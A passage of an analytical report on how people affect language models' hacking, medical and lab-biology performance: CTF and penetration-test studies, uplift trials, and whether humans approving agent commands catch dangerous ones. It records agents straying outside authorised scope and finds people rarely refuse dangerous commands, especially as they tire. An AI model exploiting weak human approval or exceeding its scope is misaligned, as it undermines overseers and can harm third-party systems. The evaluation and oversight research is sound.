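Everyone used the model in the second of the two hours, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice. Other problems could have reduced the measured uplift. Some participants had meetings to get to by the end of the second hour, and some were reluctant to cut off the model's long answers because they wanted to leave complete output for the observers. Even without these problems, the study could have detected only a large uplift.

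For the autonomous test, Wan and colleagues connected Llama 3 to an attack machine and let it run commands against a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. In 85 runs, it was good at finding services and open ports and sometimes identified a vulnerability, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Wan and colleagues did not try more advanced prompting or an agent framework, and acknowledged that a determined attacker might get further with these.

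The two tests used different targets and different scoring, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the value of a human operator. One of the experts remarked that Llama 3 "did well with evaluating potential next steps" but poorly at identifying specific exploits to try, and the autonomous runs also failed at that step. The model gave little help to a person who needed exploits, and a scaffold couldn't supply the missing knowledge either.

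### Why removing the relay changed so little

Steering greatly helped these models, while removing the relay alone seems to have changed little. The evidence for steering is stronger, since AutoPenBench found a threefold difference across 33 tasks. The evidence that the relay had little effect comes mainly from Henke's three machines, and the near-tie in Shao and colleagues' tables offers some loose support.

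The way the models failed makes both findings plausible. They forgot what they had found, stayed too long on one idea, chose the wrong exploit or set up the right one incorrectly. A person who faithfully relays text neither causes nor fixes these failures, but one who sets the next sub-task can fix several at once. The attacks also stalled early, with neither of Henke's arms getting past seven sub-tasks on any machine, so small losses in relaying had little chance to add up.

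An evaluator in 2024 who tested a model by having a person carefully relay its commands verbatim would probably have measured roughly what the model could do alone. Treating that result as the limit of what a skilled attacker could do with the model would have been a more serious mistake. Neither conclusion necessarily holds for models that can sustain a long attack and know more than the person guiding them, and some later comparisons reverse the pattern.

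## What do comparisons with models of 2025 and 2026 find?

With 2025 and 2026 models, agents working alone usually beat people who manually entered a chat model's suggestions into a terminal. People still helped when they steered an agent that ran its own commands, mostly by telling it which target to work on next. Most of this evidence comes from a live university CTF, the 2025 CSAW contest and a controlled penetration test. None of the three included a group that relayed the model's suggestions verbatim, so they give only indirect evidence about how much capability relaying hides.

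### A live contest with the same models on both sides

Tang and colleagues held their 24-hour CTF on a university campus and wrote its 17 challenges for the event, so the models were unlikely to have seen solutions in training. Easy challenges were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000, and all 17 together totaled 7,700 points. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant that offered three Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Tang and colleagues also ran each model in four scaffolds, for a total of 12 autonomous agents.

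The best agent, Sonnet 4.5 with a proprietary scaffold, solved 12 of the 17 challenges at a cost of about $95. It scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams, in roughly four hours of running time, while the contest lasted 24 hours. Its speed advantage is probably smaller than this suggests, because people eat and sleep during a contest that long. The four hours also probably leave out most of the time the agent spent on the five challenges it failed, since its average times per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours for all 17.

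Tang and colleagues mainly blame poor prompts and missing context for the human teams' losses. Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but participants most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six human conversations and nine agent logs, and judged that people who only pasted the challenge did no better than the autonomous agents. People who added their own knowledge got better results.

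On a hard challenge about an unfamiliar device's firmware, one team asked pointed questions and solved the whole first part, which no agent did. On a coding puzzle, the same team added nothing to the challenge text and failed, as the agents had.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is observational, and the agents had advantages besides good prompting. They didn't have to wait for a person to copy commands, and the agent that placed second was the best of 12, each with up to three attempts per challenge. The human participants were also fairly inexperienced, since 34 of the 41 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered a CTF. The ranking also included the 54 contestants outside the study, so it doesn't show how well people did with this assistant.

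Agents did better than human teams in every category except reverse engineering. Tang and colleagues report some large gaps, such as 44.76 percentage points in forensics, but they appear to have added up the differences for the individual challenges. On an average challenge, the share of agents that solved it exceeded the share of human teams by about 14 points in web security, 11 in forensics and three in cryptography. In reverse engineering, the human teams led by about three points.

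The developers of the best agent later returned to the five challenges it had failed and let a person intervene, an approach Tang and colleagues call pair hacking. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, enough to have won the contest. One involved reverse engineering a program that opened a graphical window, but the agent's sandbox had no display, and the agent had used up its whole budget trying to run the program.

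A person told the agent to study the code without running it, supplied a word list that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted the agent to inspect more of the code. The word list only removed an obstacle in the test environment, but the other two interventions steered the agent. Nobody gave the agent another attempt without help, so the extra attempt itself may account for part of the 800-point gain.

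### Teams that chose their own mode

At CSAW 2025, teams of up to three people had ten days to solve 16 challenges. Xi and colleagues let each team choose whether to run the model's suggestions by hand, build an autonomous agent or combine the two. The teams that worked by hand were the closest to human relays, although they also helped make the decisions. The table shows how many challenges the teams solved and the average solve rate in each category.

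| | Human-in-the-loop (17 teams) | Agent (2 teams) | Hybrid (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean challenges solved | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Median | 2 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Range | 1–8 | 5–6 | 5–9 |
| Cryptography (4 challenges) | 38% | 63% | 60% |
| Web security (3) | 29% | 50% | 33% |
| Reverse engineering (3) | 12% | 0% | 44% |
| Exploiting compiled programs (5) | 5% | 20% | 27% |
| Miscellaneous (1) | 18% | 50% | 100% |

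The reported mean of 2.7 solves per human-in-the-loop team may be slightly too low. The counts for individual challenges add up to 54 solves by the 17 teams, or 3.2 per team. The same calculation for the agent and hybrid teams matches their reported means.

Five teams are very few for comparing two modes. Self-selection is also a problem, because the organisers offered up to 25% bonus credit for autonomous or customised systems, which may have attracted the most ambitious teams. Teams also chose their own models. The best human-in-the-loop team solved eight challenges, more than either agent team.

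The agents' average could also be too high because Xi and colleagues' table leaves out the 16 of 38 participating teams that had no valid solve. If any of those 16 had built an agent, its score of zero would be missing from the mean.

Xi and colleagues suggest that agents do better on tasks that need many rounds of debugging and testing, such as exploiting compiled programs. That is reasonable, but the agents' lead in this category comes from a single challenge, which both agent teams solved but only two of the 17 human-in-the-loop teams did. Three of the other four challenges in the category went unsolved in every mode.

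The reverse engineering result fits the university contest better. Both agent teams failed all three reverse engineering challenges, while the hybrid teams succeeded in four of nine cases. Xi and colleagues think that targeted human guidance helps make sense of an unfamiliar program. In the university contest, too, a person rescued an agent on a reverse engineering challenge. The numbers are small, though, and the best agent in that contest solved two of its three reverse engineering challenges alone.

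### Forty testers and one lone agent

Yu and colleagues' study has the strongest design of the three. They sorted 40 people into 20 pairs with similar penetration-testing experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to a model. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same network. The network had an outer zone that participants could reach from the start and three internal networks behind a firewall. Each valid finding earned one to eight points, depending on its severity.

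The assisted participants used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Yu and colleagues chose this model partly because safety refusals rarely interrupted authorised testing. They also ran the same agent once without a human participant.

| | People without a model | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants or runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
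| Highest score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Findings on the internal networks | 3 of 20 people | 13 of 20 people | None |

The model raised people's scores by about 39 points on average, and the person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The agent alone still scored above the average assisted person. This resembles the general pattern in human–AI experiments, where the combination beats people alone but not the better of the two working alone. Assisted people did better on depth of access, however, since most of them got into the internal networks and the agent did not.

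The reason seems to be that the agent kept working on one entry point. It spent its time on SeaCMS, a web application in the outer zone, and none of its 22 findings were on an internal machine. One participant also began with SeaCMS. When attempts to gain further access there stalled, this person sent the model back to GoFinance, another outer-zone application, and the model got into the internal network from there. Of the 13 assisted people who got inside, 12 entered through GoFinance.

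The scoring rule made the agent's choice look better than it was. The rule gives points for findings regardless of where they are, so an agent can score well by finding many weaknesses in one area without getting any deeper.

Other participants also helped by redirecting the model. One responded to its assessment that it had exhausted its options by asking it to search more broadly, and it then broke into the internal network. Another participant, however, accepted a similar assessment and stopped. One participant cut short a slow attempt at guessing passwords and prioritized other targets. These decisions depend on a sense of when an approach is no longer productive, which a person can have without knowing the solution.

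Of the 1,131 human interventions, about 48% were steering and 35% were followed by a change in the model's line of attack. People who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This doesn't prove that intervening caused the higher scores, because an attack that is going well gives a person more decisions to make. One participant intervened 14 times and scored 12, while another who used about the same amount of model input and output intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third scored 126 with only 27 interventions, but used about three times as much text as either of them.

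Working with the same model also narrowed what people tried. Two unassisted participants entered the internal networks through the gateway. No assisted participant got in that way. One assisted person told the model to attack the gateway, but the attempt failed and the model moved on to GoFinance.

The unassisted group made 16 findings that the assisted group did not, one of them critical. Yu and colleagues catalogued 128 different findings. The two groups of people made 120 of them, so the lone agent must have made the other eight.

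A single run is weak evidence that the agent couldn't reach the internal networks. Seven of the 20 assisted people didn't reach them either. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of success as an assisted person, it would still fail 35% of the time. Three failures in three independent runs would have been much stronger evidence, because an agent with that chance of success would fail all three only about 4% of the time (0.35³). The logs make the explanation about SeaCMS credible for this run, but another run might have started with GoFinance.

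The study also can't show how much relaying through a person reduces a model's performance, because Claude Code ran the commands in both the assisted arm and the run without a person. All 20 assisted participants began by handing it the entire task, and they steered much more than they relayed. The comparison shows what a person adds to direct execution, for one fairly cheap model on one network.

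### The three studies side by side

| | Tang and colleagues | Xi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 17 new CTF challenges in 24 hours | 16 CTF challenges in ten days | One open-ended penetration test in eight hours |
| What people used | A chat assistant | Chat, an agent or both | An agent that ran its own commands |
| Agents tested alone | 12, with up to three attempts per challenge | Two teams' agents | One run |
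| Same model with and without people | The same three models on offer | No, teams chose | Yes |
| Random assignment | No | No | Yes, but only for access to the model |
| Agent alone against people | The best agent beat all but one human team | 5.5 solves against 2.7 | 76 points against 65.95 with a model |
| Result of adding a person to an agent | 800 more points | 2.2 more solves | About ten fewer points, but 13 of 20 people got into the internal networks |

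Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in who ran the commands. In the two CTFs, agents beat most people who worked through a chat window. In all three studies, a person working with an agent achieved something that the agent alone did not. So relaying commands through a person may hide much of a current model's ability, while having a person steer an agent may add to it. The CTF studies don't show how much of the agents' lead came from avoiding relaying and how much came from other differences, such as extra attempts, better prompts and more skilled teams.

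### Targets without a flag

Human judgement may matter more in an open-ended test, which has no flag to find. Evidence from professional testers partly supports this.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten professionals and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They counted only the first ten hours of the two main agents' work, to match the professionals' time. The best professional scored 111.4. An agent that combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came second with 95.2, ahead of the next professional at 90.0. The same scaffold with only OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 53.2, ahead of half the professionals. An agent can therefore compete with experts on an open-ended target.

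The best professional had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving a machine to work from, so the scores may overstate that person's lead over the second-placed agent. But the agents made more false reports than the professionals. Reviewers accepted 82% of the second-placed agent's findings and 55% of the GPT-5 version's, while eight of the ten professionals had every finding accepted. Lin and colleagues note that the sample was too small for a proper statistical test.

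Lin and colleagues also tested what a person might have added by giving the GPT-5 agent hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed. The hints had five levels of detail, and the agent found each vulnerability at least once. They conclude that the agent could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to look. When given only the name of the machine, it often reported something less serious instead of the target vulnerability. A tester facing an unfamiliar network couldn't give such precise hints, so the experiment shows what ideal steering could achieve.

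Some of the differences came from the interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a web page for controlling Windows machines remotely, but the agents struggled with its graphical controls. A human could have operated those controls for the model. The agents did better on an old server whose encryption modern browsers don't support. The professionals gave up when the page wouldn't load, but both versions of the agent got in from the command line.

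### Longer attacks and a strict relay

The length of the attack might explain why the lone agent in the matched-pair study stalled, since an attack on an internal network has to continue after the first success. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested agents on targets that required attacks of different lengths and also ran one of the strictest human relays so far. Their operator ran every command the model proposed, returned the full output, and never chose an action or corrected the model. The operator could stop a command after 30 minutes, or earlier if its output showed that it kept failing.

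The relayed model was Kimi K2.5, which is openly available, running in the old version of PentestGPT. For comparison, Lovelace and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in PentestGPT's new autonomous version. Both solved the easiest practice machine every time. The other two machines, Bob and Tr0ll, each had 14 sub-tasks.

- On Bob, Kimi completed seven sub-tasks in its only run. Claude completed all 14 in each of three runs.
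- On Tr0ll, Kimi completed nine and seven sub-tasks in two runs. Claude again completed all 14 in each of three runs.

The model, the scaffold and its memory all changed along with the relay, so this gap is not an estimate of how much capability relaying hides. The solutions to all three machines are also public, so either model may have memorized part of them.

The records of Kimi's three failed runs show that each time, the model already had findings that pointed to a way forward but didn't use them. On Tr0ll, for example, it found a file whose name was the password it needed, tried the file's contents instead, and then spent about ten rounds guessing passwords. The operator had passed on the necessary information, so lost information is unlikely to have caused the failure. A person allowed to steer the model might have noticed the mistake.

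A stronger model with direct execution still failed on a longer practice target, Enigma. Lovelace and colleagues let Claude Opus 5 attack it three times, and each run used all 60 of its allowed decisions without gaining even initial access. The agent kept splitting the work of examining and testing the same two services into smaller tasks. In two runs it never attempted exploitation, and in the third it made four unsuccessful attempts.

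The failures on Enigma and SeaCMS look almost like opposites. One agent stayed with a single entry point too long, while the other kept exploring without committing to an attack. Both had trouble deciding when to change approach, the kind of decision that people influenced in the matched-pair study. No one has yet tested whether a person could help the agent get further on Enigma, and the three runs had no human-only comparison.

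### Who steers, and which model

The participants' expertise probably explains some of the remaining difference. Yu and colleagues recruited people with penetration-testing experience, and 13 of the 20 assisted participants had at least a sustained record of independent work. They were better prepared to recognise a dead end than most of the students in the university CTF. Even so, seven of the 20 didn't reach the internal networks.

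Skill with AI can partly replace security knowledge. Tang and colleagues found that 64% of participants who reported little CTF expertise but a lot of AI expertise reached intermediate to high scores. Of those who reported neither kind of expertise, 85% solved at most one challenge. Participants rated their own expertise, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a group's average can hide a very large difference between good and bad operators.

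The strength of the model limits how much a human relay could hide. In the university CTF, the four scaffolds solved an average of 49% of the challenges with Sonnet 4.5 but 15% with Haiku 3.5. The best agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100 when Haiku replaced Sonnet, with no person involved in either case. A weak model that executes commands directly mostly fails faster. This fits Henke's 2024 result, in which GPT-4o as an agent nearly tied with ChatGPT working through a person. A stronger model gets further, so losses from the relay can add up over more steps.

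A fairly small experiment could test this. When Claude Opus 4.8 acted directly, it completed Bob in an average of 27 minutes and Tr0ll in 21. Running the same model and scaffold on the same machines, with a person relaying all text strictly verbatim, would show how much the relay reduces performance. If the model still completed all 14 sub-tasks each time, the relay would mainly have slowed it down, at least for attacks of that length.

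## Do people also lose part of a model's ability in medicine and biology?

People who use a language model for medical or biological questions often score lower than the model does alone. The largest medical trial of this effect had 1,298 participants, compared with 40 in the randomised penetration test. Biology also includes laboratory work, which still mostly requires people, so it shows what happens when a scaffold can't easily replace the person.

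### Biology questions at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult tasks from eight benchmarks relevant to weapons risk. "In silico" means that all the work took place on a computer. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, either with models or without.

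The participants with models could choose among OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and several others. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

With help from models, novices' accuracy rose a little more than threefold, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without models scored 22%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the same three scores were 10%, 41% and 31%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, by 33% to 25%.

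Even so, the best model alone beat the assisted novices on most of the tests that allowed the comparison.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | −23.9 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | −18.3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | +0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | +6.7 |

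The models answered from the question alone, while the novices could consult several models, search the web and revise their answers, so the test conditions gave the models no obvious advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions, which would explain the novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam. That lead is doubtful, though, because a few participants had found questions from that test posted in full online.

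Both the questions and the answers on these tests are text, so a participant who pasted each question into a model and submitted its reply would, on average, get that model's score. The 24-point shortfall on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test therefore comes from steering, since people made the result worse by what they asked, changed or rejected. Some of it may also come from participants not knowing which model to trust, because nobody told them which one would do best.

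Zhang and colleagues blame the shortfall on poor use of the models, including too little reliance on them. About 83% of assisted participants tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense only where the model knows more than the person, and it wouldn't have helped the CTF players who followed a model into a dead end. Refusals probably explain little of the shortfall, since almost 90% of assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

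### What patients leave out, and what they ignore

The medical trial shows more precisely where the ability is lost. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK judged written scenarios as though they had the symptoms themselves. They had to name the relevant medical conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each participant was randomly assigned GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model, and those without a model could use whatever they normally would at home. The data come from August to October 2024, so all three models are old.

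| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model were better at naming conditions than people with one, and about as good at choosing care. The models had much of the necessary knowledge, but the participants didn't benefit from it.

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned. On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. Roughly 26 percentage points of the loss therefore occurred before the model gave its advice, and at least another 34 occurred between the advice and the person's final answer.

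The first loss came partly from missing information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message described only part of the scenario, and in nine of those the person never added more symptoms. But the models also reacted erratically to wording. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

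The second loss came from people choosing badly among the models' suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. That is barely better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

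The scoring may exaggerate the overall loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that named many conditions had more chances to match than a person who named one. This doesn't affect the result for the level of care, where people and models each had to choose a single option and the gap between them was much smaller.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios didn't predict which ones real people would find hard. Evaluators should therefore be wary of using a second model in place of the human when they measure how much of a model's hacking ability is lost when a person carries out its instructions.

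The trial was easier than real life in one respect, because the participants had a complete written description that they could have pasted into the chat. Real patients have symptoms but no such description. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the resulting distance between patient and model the preformulation gap, and notes that doctors have long closed it by asking questions. The paper also cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a newer system, in which the advice on borderline cases shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms.

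Better software can probably recover some of the lost ability. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study offered to 5,960 US adults, clinicians rated conversations with structured agents as more comprehensive than those with a minimally prompted chatbot. The agents helped people prepare for an appointment, which is easier than diagnosis.

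### Novices in a real laboratory

In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That result did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group had the internet, and the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

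Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so this result doesn't show that the models were useless. People with models did better in four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis of all the tasks together estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

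Novices' lack of manual skill is a plausible explanation for the weak result. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A novice can understand a correct instruction and still fail for lack of a steady hand or a trained eye. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that people learn these skills better from watching than from reading. If this explanation is right, none of the model's ability was lost in relaying, because the model has no manual skill.

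In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans showed that this explanation covers only part of the failure. They reread the laboratory notebooks and model conversations for one of the tasks, molecular cloning. This task begins with a planning step that needs only a computer. The original count suggested that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so nearly all the failures seemed to have happened at the bench.

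But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If the other 31 had also had workable plans and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned badly may also have been clumsier. Still, 31 of the 48 failures involved a plan that would have failed however skillfully it was carried out, while the other 17 are consistent with a lack of manual skill.

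Much of this came from the models' own limits rather than from the people using them, because the models often gave wrong advice at the planning step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better, so repeating the trial with current models could show a larger benefit. Adding a third group of experienced technicians who follow the model's instructions exactly would separate the quality of the advice from the practical skill of the person following it.

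Manual skill may also be less of a barrier than it seems. Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that basic hand techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people without models succeeded at the cell culture task, which the organisers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

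### Commands can be copied exactly

People in these trials lowered their scores by leaving out things the model needed and by overlooking or rejecting its good suggestions. The same habits appear in hacking, where many players in the university CTF pasted in the challenge and added nothing. Training doesn't reliably prevent this. Bean and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which radiologists and other physicians working with AI did worse than the AI alone.

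The size of the loss in these medical trials doesn't carry over to hacking. A participant in the medical trial who settled on the wrong condition never found out, while a hacker who runs a wrong command usually gets an error message and can try again. But an attack has far more steps than a short conversation about symptoms, so there are more points where people can lose some of the model's ability. People can also add something in hacking that they didn't add in these medical trials, as the professional testers did when they steered an agent into the internal networks.

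The biggest difference is that the loss is easier to remove in hacking than in medicine. A command has the same effect whether an expert, a novice or a program enters it, and the computer's reply is already text. A scaffold that returns the full output to the model prevents the first kind of loss in the medical trial, where people described only part of the problem. It also prevents the second kind, where people had to decide whether to believe the model, because it runs the model's commands automatically. Patients have no equivalent, because someone must first put their symptoms into words.

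A low score for novices hacking through a chat window is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, because it only measures how those people did with that interface, and an attacker can switch to an agent. Agents still have trouble with some digital tasks, such as using the graphical controls on the live university network, but these are a small part of the work. A low score in the laboratory is better evidence of a real barrier, at least for failures that good advice wouldn't have fixed.

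That barrier is also starting to weaken. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that do some digital design work on their own while people do the physical experiments. Riddle (2026) reported in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* that companies are building robotic laboratories to take over the most laborious tasks. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and laboratory instruments, but the researchers still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results.

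## Does the person who runs the commands act as a safeguard?

In a laboratory, a person supplies manual skill that a language model lacks. At a terminal, software can type the commands, so the main reason to keep a person there may be that they can refuse. Someone who reads a command before running it may notice that it would delete data or reach a system outside the agreed scope. People sometimes catch such commands, but they also let many through.

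### What a person needs to prevent harm

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes the ability to stay attentive) and intentions that fit the role. For someone running a model's commands, this comes down to five practical requirements:

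- Understanding the step. The person knows what the command would do, and to which machine.
- Time to judge it. A few seconds may be too short to work out what a long command does.
- Independent information. Someone who relies only on the model's own explanation is checking the model against itself. A written list of authorised addresses is a separate source.
- Power to refuse. The command must not run until the person agrees, or the person must be able to stop it before it does damage.
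- A wish to prevent harm.

A person who relays a model's commands verbatim cannot, by definition, refuse to run them. An evaluator could let that person veto dangerous commands and log each refusal, but a refusal changes what the model does next, so the run no longer measures the model alone. The veto is mostly unnecessary on an isolated practice network, so measurement and protection conflict mainly when a test touches systems that people depend on.

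### Attackers and authorised testers

An attacker fails the last requirement. The attacker may understand every command and have plenty of time, and may even refuse some of the model's suggestions, such as a noisy scan that would alert the defenders, but those refusals protect the attack. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone with ill intent can use an oversight position to increase a risk, and a skilled attacker who corrects the model's mistakes does this. The attacker may still be a bottleneck, since people are slow and get tired. A developer who counts the human in the loop as protection against misuse is relying on the attacker's restraint.

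An authorised tester has reasons to prevent harm, because acting outside the agreed scope can damage a third party's system and break the agreement with the client. But Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when the person who oversees a system also uses it to reach their own goal. If the client judges a tester by the number of weaknesses found, the tester also has some reason to follow a lead into a network outside the scope.

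Many offensive tools also give the tester little chance to object. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers and found that offensive agents are more autonomous than defensive agents, which often have to wait for human approval.

### The case for keeping a person there

Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 103 of them in security-related jobs. Of the 167, 142 (85.0%) said they would keep a person involved to some extent even if a system could complete the whole technical workflow by itself.

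Those 142 respondents could give up to two reasons. The most common was controlling risk and safety boundaries (65.5%), followed by verifying results (53.5%) and making decisions about the attack (40.8%). The question assumed a fully capable system, so the weaknesses of current models don't fully explain the answers. One respondent's team had slowed down its automation because the team found current models aggressive and hard to control, especially in long tasks on systems that a business needs to keep running.

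The survey also provides weak evidence that running commands by hand keeps a test within its scope. Of the 18 people who mainly used a model for local assistance, where the person does the work with the model's advice, one named deviation from the scope or safety boundaries as a frequent problem. Of the 60 who mainly handed the model a goal and supervised it, 26 did (43.3%). The difference could arise because people filter out bad commands, or because a model that only gives advice has fewer opportunities to go wrong. Respondents could also name only two problems, so those using local assistance may have left scope out because poor advice bothered them more.

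Nearly 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, and the participants were volunteers, so the 85% figure may not hold elsewhere. A bigger limitation is that practitioners' belief in oversight doesn't show that oversight works.

Some direct evidence suggests that the person can act as a safeguard. In the controlled test that Yu and colleagues ran with 40 people, the model identified targets outside the scope, one assisted participant explicitly prohibited them, and the model did not proceed. Of the 1,131 human interventions in that test, 243 (21.5%) restricted or stopped the model. Not all of these were about safety, since stopping a slow password-guessing attempt also counts.

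### Quick approval may be sensible

Participants in the university CTF held by Tang and colleagues rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the assistant suggested. They took a median of 23 seconds to return the output, including the time to run the command and copy the result, so they spent less than that thinking. When the assistant proposed next steps and the user just agreed, the median was 14 seconds.

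These numbers, like the challenge author's view of such users as an interface, seem to count against the idea that the users act as a safeguard, but they don't prove that people were inattentive. The commands ran against deliberately vulnerable targets, and a wrong one usually wasted only a little time, so users had little reason to refuse. An experienced player may also recognise a harmless command at a glance.

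Checking every command also takes time. Suppose a careful check takes one minute and one command in 1,000 is harmful. A person would then spend almost 17 hours checking for each harmful command found. That may be worthwhile on a hospital's network, but hardly in a student competition. Sterz and colleagues accept that it can be rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system works reliably, even though they are then less able to catch the rare failure.

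Software developers seem to make this trade-off deliberately at least some of the time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners who use coding agents and surveyed another 115. How closely people looked at an action depended on its consequences, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

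### What happens when a command really is dangerous

An approval rate can't separate good judgement from inattention. For that, an experimenter has to know which commands a careful person ought to refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in a special test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

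In this experiment, the testers added almost no protection beyond the classifier, refusing only six commands that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing permission prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working on somebody else's project in an artificial environment, where they had little to lose. The low stakes could explain why they rarely refused, but not, on their own, why the refusal rate fell from 17% to 5%, since the stakes didn't change during a session. Testers may have grown tired, or those who click through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth.

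People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one condition, 34 participants with no professional software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. They blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond the assigned task and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so they weren't refusing at random. They averaged about eight seconds per action, less than the CTF players took to return a command's output.

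Eight seconds can be enough to judge a request that is easy to understand, and Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. But it is often hard to tell from a terminal command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classed the approval prompt as uninformative in 31 of the 290 reports it examined. In one example, a short command looks routine but runs a script, so anyone who approves the command also approves everything in the script. The person running a model's commands has the same problem whenever the model writes a program and then outputs a command to run it.

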